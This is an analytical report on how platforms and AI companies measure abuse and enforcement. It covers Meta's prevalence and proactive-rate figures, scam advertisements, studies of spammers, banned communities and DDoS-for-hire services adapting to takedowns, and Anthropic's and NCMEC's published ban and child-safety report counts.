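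Bejar argues that Meta's choice of metrics determined what it worked on: "For Meta, a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist." In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a newspaper account of his time at the company, he and a colleague described managers who had built their careers on steadily improving prevalence figures and did not want to hear that the approach wasn't working. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and said the company acted on both. Bejar is not a neutral witness, but the incentive he describes is plausible, because a manager whose success depends on prevalence gains nothing from stopping a cruel message that breaks no rule.

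### Hate speech on Facebook

Frances Haugen, a data scientist who left Facebook in May 2021, secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, which her lawyers used in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One internal study from 2021, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. At the time, Facebook reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech.

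The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose people publish a million hateful posts and Facebook removes 40,000, or 4% of them. If its own systems found 38,800 of the removed posts and users reported the other 1,200, its systems found 97% of what it removed.

- Proactive rate: 38,800 ÷ 40,000 = 97%
- Recall: 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4%

The proactive rate can rise when protection gets worse. If users become discouraged and their reports lead to 400 removals instead of 1,200, the proactive rate rises to 99% while recall falls to 3.9%.

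Haugen explained the difference to a committee of the British Parliament (UK Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). The rate shows only who found the removed posts first, but the committee's chair had described the 97% as the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) made the same mistake about an earlier figure of 94%, from Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress. Because legislators and reporters misread the rate in the company's favour, it is a poor basis for public oversight, even if the company defines it accurately in its own documents.

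Facebook's internal estimates were rough. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, one document estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech and expressed doubt that it could exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. Another estimated that the company deleted less than 5% and described even that figure as optimistic. The documents may not all have counted hate speech in the same way. CNN (2021) reported that the share was low because there was too much material for human reviewers and algorithms struggled to classify posts whose meaning depended on context.

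These estimates imply that platforms miss a very large amount of abuse. Facebook removed 22.1 million posts for hate speech in the third quarter of 2020. If that was 3–5% of the total, people published between 440 million and 740 million hateful posts in those three months. Even the higher number would be well under 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people now publish on Meta's services in a quarter, so a platform can miss most hate speech even when hate speech is a small share of its content.

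In Facebook's main reply, Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. Facebook automatically deletes a post only when it is confident that the post is hate speech, because a looser standard would also remove posts by people who describe or condemn hatred they have experienced. It shows less certain cases to fewer people and stops recommending groups that often post them. Rosen therefore considered prevalence the better test. It had fallen by almost half in nine months, to 0.05% of views.

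This is a reasonable defence of Facebook's treatment of users, who may have seen much less hate speech even though most of it stayed online. It is less reassuring about how well Facebook can learn from misuse. Classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, and reviewers mostly see flagged posts, so if Facebook takes no action on 95% of hate speech, the training data may leave out some kinds of it entirely. Reviewers can find those kinds in a random sample of views, provided the company studies the violations in the sample as well as counting them.

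Haugen doubted the prevalence figures because Facebook could not detect hate speech very well. But people can label a random sample correctly even if the classifiers are poor, so weak detection alone doesn't discredit the estimate. Her stronger objection was that hateful content might be concentrated in a small part of the population, which an average would not show.

### Scam advertisements

Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This enforcement count and proactive rate don't measure how many scam advertisements people saw. Late in 2025, Reuters published unreleased internal estimates from Meta, in articles available through the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

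According to an internal document from December 2024, Meta's platforms showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. Dividing Meta's 159 million removals by this number would not give recall, because the removal count includes each advertisement once, while the daily figure includes every time a user sees one. The daily figure is closer to a prevalence estimate, and it is more alarming than the removal count. It would amount to more than five trillion views a year, excluding any advertisements Meta had already blocked.

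Some of those advertisements came from accounts that Meta's systems had already flagged. Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty, and charged other suspected advertisers higher prices to discourage them. Such a high threshold raises precision but lowers recall, since even an advertiser with a 90% probability of fraud can stay. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

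The documents also show how a company can raise its proactive rate by neglecting user reports. Reports that it ignores or wrongly rejects lead to no removals, so they don't count against the rate. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users submitted about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. This estimate covers messages, so it doesn't directly apply to the 92% figure for advertisements in 2025.

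Meta also estimated internally that scams and other banned advertising would bring in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, or about $16 billion. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate advertisements. He said the true number was lower but did not give it. A stricter definition can make an estimate too low. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the platform's rules. The rest included fake concert tickets and false job offers that broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

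Stone also pointed to a 58% fall in users' reports of scam advertisements over 18 months. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had stopped bothering to report them. A survey of randomly chosen users, or a published prevalence estimate from Meta, could distinguish between these explanations.

A company may have a good internal measure of abuse and still not act on it. Meta calculated in 2024 that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, even though its measures seemed to work, and by mid-2025 the share Meta measured was back to about 16%. According to Stone, the team was always meant to be temporary, and Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including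 in China.

The clearest case of a target distorting a measure comes from Japan. Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging how well it dealt with scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. One document described the aim as managing "prevalence perception". By the end, staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Japan did not introduce the mandatory identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared, and the company added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

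Stone replied that this was not misleading because Meta also deleted the advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. The deletions probably protected some people. But if there were 10,000 scam advertisements and the popular searches found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would reduce the regulator's result to zero and the total by only 5%. The searches were a rough sample of all scam advertisements until Meta learned which searches the regulators would run.

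### Conditions for a useful measure

A company can learn from a measure only if the people whose work is being evaluated cannot choose what gets counted. Random sampling prevents them from choosing because nobody knows beforehand which views will be selected. The company must also keep its definitions the same long enough to compare results over time, or relabel old samples whenever the definitions change. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a new safeguard worked or its reviewers became stricter. To find out whether the safeguard caused an improvement, it also needs a comparison group such as Instagram's holdout.

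Outsiders need to be able to check these figures, and so far Meta has mostly decided how much they can see. It asked experts to review its metrics, and their requests included prevalence figures for particular parts of the world. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) promised some of the requested additions and rejected a few as not feasible. The regional figures matter because enforcement is uneven. In one internal study among Haugen's documents, Facebook staff called the rate of action against hate speech in Afghanistan "worryingly low", and another document described a lack of classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. A global average of 0.05% could hide far higher levels in countries where Facebook was least able to detect the abuse. In 2021 the company also committed to an audit of its metrics by the accounting firm EY. If the audit only confirms that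 Facebook calculated its figures correctly, it won't show whether the definitions leave out content that hurts people.

Outsiders can survey people who use Facebook, though they can't draw a random sample of what those people see. Lubin and colleagues point to surveys by the University of Southern California's Neely Center, which reuses questions that companies once asked internally and compares answers across platforms. They concede that such surveys are subjective, harder to collect than data on clicks and views, and probably slower to reflect product changes. They therefore treat surveys as a check on the companies' own figures, and suggest that courts could also order platforms to share data from their experiments.

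Bejar wants regulators to require regular surveys of teenagers, with results published every quarter. He would penalise a company if fewer than 90% of teenagers said they knew what to do when something bad happened and that doing it helped. This would direct attention to harm that prevalence figures leave out, but it would also give companies a strong reason to influence the answers. Someone else would therefore have to choose the sample and ask the questions.

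## Studies of how offenders respond to platform enforcement

A company can measure abuse well and still learn too slowly, because offenders change their methods once enforcement starts to affect them. Researchers have tracked how spammers, hateful communities, people who rent out cyberattacks and other offenders responded to bans and takedowns. Enforcement set most of them back. Some recovered within hours, others lost most of their audience, and a few gave up.

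### The cycle of attack and defence

*Facebook Immune System* (2011), by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the contest between Facebook and its attackers from the company's side. All three worked at Facebook, whose system checked 25 billion user actions a day for spam, fake accounts and phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords. They divide an attack into four phases, which repeat until the attacker gives up.

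| Phase | What is happening | Facebook tries to | The attacker tries to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Abuse spreads and Facebook has not noticed | Shorten it | Prolong it |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Shorten it | Prolong it |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Prolong it | Shorten it |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a new method | Prolong it | Shorten it |

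Most of the abuse gets through in the first two phases. Suppose an attack runs unnoticed for 8 hours and Facebook takes another 4 to respond, then the attacker takes 24 hours to notice the response and 36 more to get around it. Abuse gets through for 12 hours out of every 72, or 17% of the time. If Facebook halves the first two phases or doubles the last two, that share falls to 9%. Either change also cuts the attacker's profit, and Stein and colleagues expect an attack to end only when it is no longer profitable.

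To shorten the early phases, Facebook relied on user reports and searches for unusual patterns, and it was willing to act on rough classifiers. Its engineers considered a false-positive rate of 2% today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, better than 1% tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. To prolong the later phases, Facebook hid its response. Suspected phishers could still see their own messages but nobody else could, so a test message would not reveal the block.

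Facebook also looked for features of an attack that were hard for attackers to change. Early phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter. They got past the filter by adding stray punctuation, HTML tags and images, which took almost no effort. When Facebook began to use the IP addresses the messages came from, the phishers had to switch to networks of hijacked computers.

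Lessons from abuse therefore go out of date at different speeds. A classifier that has learned an attacker's wording may soon be useless, but one that has learned something the attacker can't easily replace should last longer. Stein and colleagues give examples of this from a system they helped build, so their account is weak evidence of how well it worked. Studies of Twitter provide more reliable numbers.

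### Spam accounts on Twitter

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months and the 80 million tweets they had sent. Twitter closed 77% of the accounts within a day of their first tweet. Thomas's 2013 dissertation, *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, includes the same research and adds that Twitter had closed 92% within three days and that 89% had fewer than ten followers.

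These figures cover only accounts that Twitter caught, so Twitter was probably slower than they suggest. Although Twitter suspended most accounts quickly, the 2011 study found five spam campaigns that lasted for months. Together they controlled about 145,000 accounts, so they could keep running while losing some every day.

Other people sold such accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 of them from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of 4 cents each. Twitter's existing defences eventually caught only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed unused, since inactive accounts provide little evidence of abuse. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the sellers' automated sign-ups from registration details, such as the structure of the names and the time taken to fill in the form. It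 found several million accounts in about a year of past registrations. In active months, these sellers had registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including unsold ones. The researchers immediately placed new orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. One seller wrote that everyone's stock was gone, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers ordered again, and 54% of the 6,879 accounts they received were already suspended.

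Sellers did not noticeably raise their prices after Twitter's suspensions, but spammers had to buy more accounts to get one that worked. At 4 cents for each account delivered, a working account cost about 40 cents just after the suspensions, roughly ten times as much as before, and about 9 cents two weeks later. Some sellers promised to replace dead accounts and so bore the extra cost themselves. The researchers did not measure whether ordinary users saw less spam during those two weeks.

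The sellers could restock quickly because they had plenty of IP addresses to register from. Twitter slowed down repeated sign-ups from a single address, so sellers spread theirs over thousands, probably on hijacked computers. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. They split a day's accounts from one seller into two halves and checked how many addresses appeared in both. If the first half used *m* addresses, the second used *c*, and *r* appeared in both, the estimated total is:

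N = (m + 1)(c + 1) ÷ (r + 1) − 1

Each half has 500 addresses and 11 appear in both, which puts the seller's total at about 20,900. If the seller had only 1,000 addresses, about 250 would appear in both halves. The estimates for the ten best-supplied sellers ranged from about 4,400 to 21,800 addresses on a single day.

The classifier's success also depended on surprise, because Thomas and colleagues used it only on accounts that sellers had registered before they could know what it looked for. Even so, several sellers changed their sign-up software around October and January, and the researchers had to buy more accounts to learn the new patterns. Sellers or their customers also tried to use the appeals process. They requested reinstatement for very few of the suspended accounts, and 93% of the accounts with requests were fraudulent.

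### Banned communities and their audiences

The account sellers returned to the service that had shut them out. Other offenders move to a different service, which reduces abuse on the first without necessarily reducing it overall. This is called displacement, a term that also covers shifts to another place, target or method after enforcement.

Suppose a community publishes 1,000 hateful posts a week until a platform bans it. Its members then publish 100 a week elsewhere on the platform and 300 on a new site. The platform's data would correctly show a 90% fall, but the total across both sites has fallen by only 60%. The difference arises because a third of the abuse that left the platform has reappeared on the new site, which the platform's data don't cover.

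Two studies of Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, cover different parts of this calculation. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. They used more than 100 million posts and comments to list the hateful terms typical of the two forums, then compared the members' later behaviour with that of similar users. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of the terms by at least 80%, and hate speech did not change significantly in the forums they moved to.

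The ban therefore reduced hate speech on Reddit rather than moving it elsewhere on the site. A fixed list of terms can miss new slang for old insults, but missed slang would have to explain most of the 80% fall to overturn the result. More importantly, the study did not measure what people who left Reddit wrote on other sites.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two Reddit communities to new sites: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. After Reddit acted against them, both set up their own websites, where they had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the users who had come from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. A smaller community is an improvement if the danger is that many people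 see hateful posts, but a smaller and angrier one may be worse if the danger is that a few committed people become violent.

The largest test came after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, tracked a panel of more than 500,000 active users. People who had followed the removed accounts spread less misinformation afterwards, and many other users who had spread misinformation left Twitter on their own. The researchers could not determine how large the removals' effect was, because the attack itself may have changed what people posted.

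The same problem affects a more dramatic figure from those weeks. *Temporal Analysis of Misinformation on Parler* (2023) cites a 73% fall in online misinformation about election fraud shortly after Twitter suspended Trump and after Parler, a rival network popular with his supporters, went offline. Congress had also just certified the election result, so people had less reason to argue about it.

Bans of single influencers are easier to study because they don't all coincide with a national crisis. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of the field, describes an analysis of 49 million tweets from the six months before and after Twitter banned three influencers, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Many of the ideas associated with them became significantly less popular after the bans. The review also reports that banned people's audiences tend to shrink on other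 platforms, but that bans can harden the views of remaining followers and, at least for a while, draw attention to the banned person. According to the review, these results vary by platform and by how long after the ban researchers measure the effects.

All these offenders wanted an audience, which is hard to move to another platform because most followers will not install a new app to hear from someone they used to come across by chance. A person who uses a chatbot to write malware has no followers to lose, so the encouraging results from deplatforming may have little bearing on AI misuse.

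### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

A closer parallel is the market for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, where customers can switch to a competitor if a seller closes. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell them for as little as a few dollars a month to customers such as gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

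On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Their findings are mostly sobering, even though some of them had worked with the police on the operation and might have been tempted to overstate its success.

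After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a web address very similar to the old one. After the second wave, all 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. The operators had apparently learned from the first wave. The median time between registering a new address and reopening fell from 8 hours to 2, and the share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%. These numbers are small, so chance may explain part of the change.

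Customers did not come back so readily, and the reopened sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. From the targeted booters alone, the researchers would have concluded that the operation was a great success, but they also had four sources of data on the attacks themselves. Two used honeypots, which are decoy servers that attackers try to exploit. The third was Netscout, a company that helps its clients resist attacks, and the fourth was the running total of attacks that many booters advertise on their sites.

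| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout (UDP attacks) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

UDP is an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for trends and seasons. For Hopscotch, the model's coefficient for the takedown is −0.50, so the expected number of attacks is multiplied by e^−0.50, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. All four falls are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Hopscotch runs from 3% to 62%.

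The timing adds to the uncertainty because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues applied the same model to Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, and found a fall of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in Netscout's UDP data, about the same as after the takedown a year later. The other two sources showed no significant fall in 2021, which is the best reason to think the takedown had some effect. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit on that effect.

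Whatever the size of the effect, attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks, much as they had after a smaller takedown in 2018. The second wave had no significant effect on attacks in any of the four sources.

The targeted booters never regained their visitors, so the recovery must have come from elsewhere. Two large booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks had survived both waves, but they grew no faster than before. New, smaller booters made up the difference in the self-reported figures, and some customers may have switched to other methods of attack. The police had cut particular sellers off from their customers without removing the demand. An AI company that bans a user is in a worse position than these researchers because it can observe its own service but not the whole market.

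Some effects may last longer than the fall in attacks. Two operators openly quit, and one described the income as risky and unsustainable. Users of a popular hacking forum, who had often described booters as legal a few years earlier, now wrote more about the risk of arrest. Britain's National Crime Agency had encouraged this fear by setting up fake booters and warning anyone who registered.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, which makes a coincidence less likely. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended.

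### Displacement in Meta's investigations

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, reaches a similar conclusion from the company's own cases: "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." This is a judgement by Meta's investigators about operations they chose to describe, without comparison groups or a count of operations that ended. The conclusion is still notable because a company has an interest in claiming more for its enforcement, but Meta also has a reason to stress displacement, since the report argues that banks, governments and other companies must share the work.

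The report's most detailed example is Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022. Meta classes it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. By late 2024 Doppelganger relied on submitting large numbers of crude advertisements, each with a little text over an image. Meta's systems usually blocked them before anyone saw them.

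In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election, and by late May the campaign was targeting France and Germany again. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it had set up several smaller campaigns that used different methods. One supported a party in Armenia's election and courted Armenians abroad through invented people with AI-generated faces. Another ran opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and other countries, then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics.

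Meta argues that constant pressure forces these operators to change and lowers the quality of their work. Its own figures only partly support this. The old high-volume method built no audience, but three of the offshoots had roughly 30,000 followers between them on Facebook and Instagram, though some of those may be fake and some will have been counted more than once. That is still a tiny audience for a state-backed campaign. Years of enforcement appear to have kept Doppelganger's reach very low on Meta's platforms without persuading its sponsors to stop paying for it.

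Scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminals force trafficked people to defraud strangers online, seem to have moved. As police and companies put pressure on the compounds, authorities in Sri Lanka arrested more than a thousand foreigners linked to cybercrime, and police from the United Arab Emirates and Thailand raided several scam centres. Meta is right to call these only signs of displacement, because arrests in a new country may show that scammers have arrived there or that the local police have started looking for them.

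Scammers have also changed whom they impersonate. Many used faked videos of celebrities to promote fraudulent investments. Meta says its detection systems contributed to a fall of more than 80% in user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities. As those defences improved, scammers increasingly posed as doctors, soldiers, aid workers and financial advisers. Victims find it harder to verify an unknown local doctor than a film star, so they may also be less likely to realise they should report the scam. The fall in reports suggests that scams impersonating those celebrities became less common, but it doesn't show whether people lost less money to impersonators overall.

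### The cost of starting again

These studies suggest that enforcement often reduces offenders' reach and raises their costs but seldom ends an operation that has money and a reason to continue. How long the setback lasts depends largely on what the offender has to replace. A booter could replace a web address in hours, and account sellers were rebuilding their stock within two weeks. But the reopened booters still had fewer visitors months later than before, and the communities that left Reddit were smaller on their new sites.

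A company can make accounts more expensive to replace. In the market that Thomas and colleagues studied, a thousand Twitter accounts cost $30 on average without confirmed email addresses and $47 with them. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents each without a verified phone number and between 45 cents and $1.50 with one. Twitter's CAPTCHAs did not stop sellers, who failed 92% of them but still registered thousands of accounts because another attempt cost almost nothing.

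Even a price of $1.50 per account matters only to someone who needs many accounts. A spammer who earns a few cents from each account would lose money, but the price would hardly affect a government or a fraudster who expects to take thousands of dollars from one victim. Requiring a phone number also burdens honest users, some of whom have good reasons not to give theirs to a company.

Companies can also act before an attack begins. In Taiwan, scammers imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores and registered a slightly different web address each time Meta blocked one. Meta then checked newly registered addresses for names similar to the stores' and blocked more than 10,000, many of them identified before the scammers could use them on its platforms. This cut the attack phase of the 2011 cycle to almost nothing for the addresses it caught.

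Another approach is to take away several of a network's resources at once. In May 2026 Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups connected to scam networks. As part of the same operation, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits and Thai police arrested 63 people. A network that has lost its money, its internet connection and some of its staff should take longer to recover than one that has lost only accounts. But these figures measure only enforcement, and showing how long the scammers were unable to operate would require a study like the one on booters.

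Some lessons remain useful for years. In 2026 Meta found about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that someone had apparently mass-produced and left unused so that they would look established when sold. Thomas and colleagues described the same trade in 2013, and its main defence against detection is still that unused accounts reveal very little. Meta detected these accounts partly through another familiar clue, their computer-generated names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of Hindi letters.

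## Enforcement counts published by AI companies

AI companies publish far fewer figures about misuse than social platforms do, and most of those are enforcement counts. Anthropic's half-yearly counts of banned accounts are worth examining closely because they show a large change, and because the company also publishes appeals figures that offer some clues to the cause.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

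Anthropic counted 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, the first period in the series (Anthropic, 2025), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeal overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
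| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic published the new total without explaining it.

User growth probably accounts for some of the rise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls Anthropic one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. But bans fell by 37% between the first two periods, when the company was presumably growing too, so they don't simply follow the number of users. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of active accounts alongside its ban counts, so outsiders can't work out what share of accounts it bans.

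The stated scope of the count has also widened. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total can now include someone who signs up from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, even if they never asked for anything harmful. The new wording alone can't explain the jump from 1.45 million to 11.4 million, because it first appeared with the lower figure and was unchanged six months later, when the total reached the higher one. Anthropic may have started enforcing its regional rules or its terms much more strictly in 2026, but it doesn't publish a breakdown of bans by reason that would show this.

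Mass account creation, which caused the wild swings in Facebook's count of fake accounts, may explain some of the rise in bans, but the appeals suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. If the extra 10 million bans had all hit fake accounts whose owners never appealed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000. Instead, they rose almost as fast as bans. Many of the banned accounts could still have been fake. At the highest appeal rate in the series, 5.1 per 100 bans, 398,000 appeals would correspond to about 7.8 million bans, which leaves 3.6 million accounts that nobody tried to recover. Known cases are far smaller. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) describes 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to attempts to copy its models, which would be only 0.2% of the bans.

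Better detection would also raise the count. Anthropic explained in its DSA report that its classifiers are versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular violations, and that it can run several at once. Adding a classifier, or lowering the threshold for acting on an existing one, could therefore produce many bans in the first weeks even if users behaved as before.

The effects of these causes multiply. If the number of users doubled, Anthropic caught twice the share of offenders, and the rules it enforced covered twice as many accounts, bans would rise eightfold even if no user had become more likely to misuse Claude. The published data make it unlikely that either a change of wording or a surge in abandoned fake accounts explains the rise in bans alone, but they can't separate the effects of user growth, better detection, and stricter enforcement of the regional rules.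 To separate them, Anthropic would have to publish the number of active accounts and the reasons for its bans.

Even with Anthropic's case reports, nobody outside the company knows what a typical banned user did. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers the most notable and novel activity Anthropic found, which the company says is not "typical misuse".

The overturn rate on appeals more than tripled, to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have started issuing bans that are easier to get wrong and easier to correct, such as bans on people it mistakenly thought were in unsupported countries. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient.

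Successful appeals set a rough minimum for wrongful bans, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for platforms. For Anthropic, that minimum was 42,000 in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of all bans, up from 0.1% in the previous half-year. Appeals also set a maximum if wrongly banned users are at least as likely to appeal as other banned users and reviewers recognise every mistake they are asked to correct. The error rate for all bans then can't be higher than the rate among appeals, which puts the maximum at about 1.2 million accounts. This range is too wide to show whether Anthropic's enforcement is careful. Meta narrows the equivalent range for posts by having people recheck a random sample of its removals, and Anthropic could do the same for bans.

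### Child-safety reports

US companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Anthropic's figures for these reports have risen even faster than its bans, but it has changed how it counts them.

| Period | Anthropic's reports to NCMEC | Detection methods it named |
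|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 reports | Hash matching and classifiers, with a figure for each |

Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. It can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, so Anthropic added a classifier for new material.

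Anthropic's increase from 5,005 to 15,079 doesn't mean that the amount of content tripled, because the first number counts pieces of content and the second counts reports, which can each include several pieces. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI filed 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, or 3.4 pieces per report. A year later, it filed 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces, or slightly less than one per report. At those ratios, Anthropic's 15,079 reports would cover anywhere from about 15,000 pieces to more than 50,000.

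In this case, the published data can test one of the explanations. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of the 2026 reports to hash matching and only 2,018 to the classifier for new material. (Another 193 concern grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't say why.) In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces, and hash matching was the only method it named. It now counts reports instead of pieces, but hash matching alone produced about 20 times the earlier number, so the new classifier can't be the main reason for the rise. More users, more uploads, a longer list of known images or a looser standard for a match could each have contributed. If Anthropic also published its bans by method and reason, outsiders could test explanations for those too.

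OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's figure. This ratio doesn't show how dangerous ChatGPT is by comparison, because the two companies have different numbers of users and OpenAI's count includes requests for abuse material as well as uploads. OpenAI may also report one image several times if it finds it in different accounts, and it files supplementary reports when it has more information about a serious case. These follow-ups are useful to the police, but they make the count a poor measure of how many people offended.

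The same page gives no total for banned accounts, so outsiders can't compare the two companies on fraud, hacking or any other kind of misuse except child safety, where a comparison is possible but difficult.

### The surge in AI-related reports

NCMEC's statistics show that an enforcement count can badly mislead people who don't know what it includes. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an apparent 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025.

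Most of the increase came from Amazon scanning material it intended to train models on. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon AI Services. Bloomberg had traced the reports to this scanning in January 2026, in an investigation that The Star also published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that its reports were hash matches with known images and that none involved AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag anything remotely similar, which produced what it called a high percentage of false positives, so an unknown share of its reports didn't concern abuse material.

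NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the rest. Its figures are all rounded down, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed instructions to try to generate such material | 30,000 |
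| Users who altered or manipulated an abuse file with AI, without typed instructions | 145,000 |
| Other abuse with the help of AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |

The reports about people who made, possessed or tried to make AI-generated abuse material total about 182,000, or 12% of all reports, and some of the 133,000 unexplained reports may belong with them. Nobody can say how fast this kind of misuse is growing, because the 67,000 reports from 2024 were not broken down this way. Those may also include reports about training data, since Amazon's AI division filed about 31,000 reports of all kinds that year.

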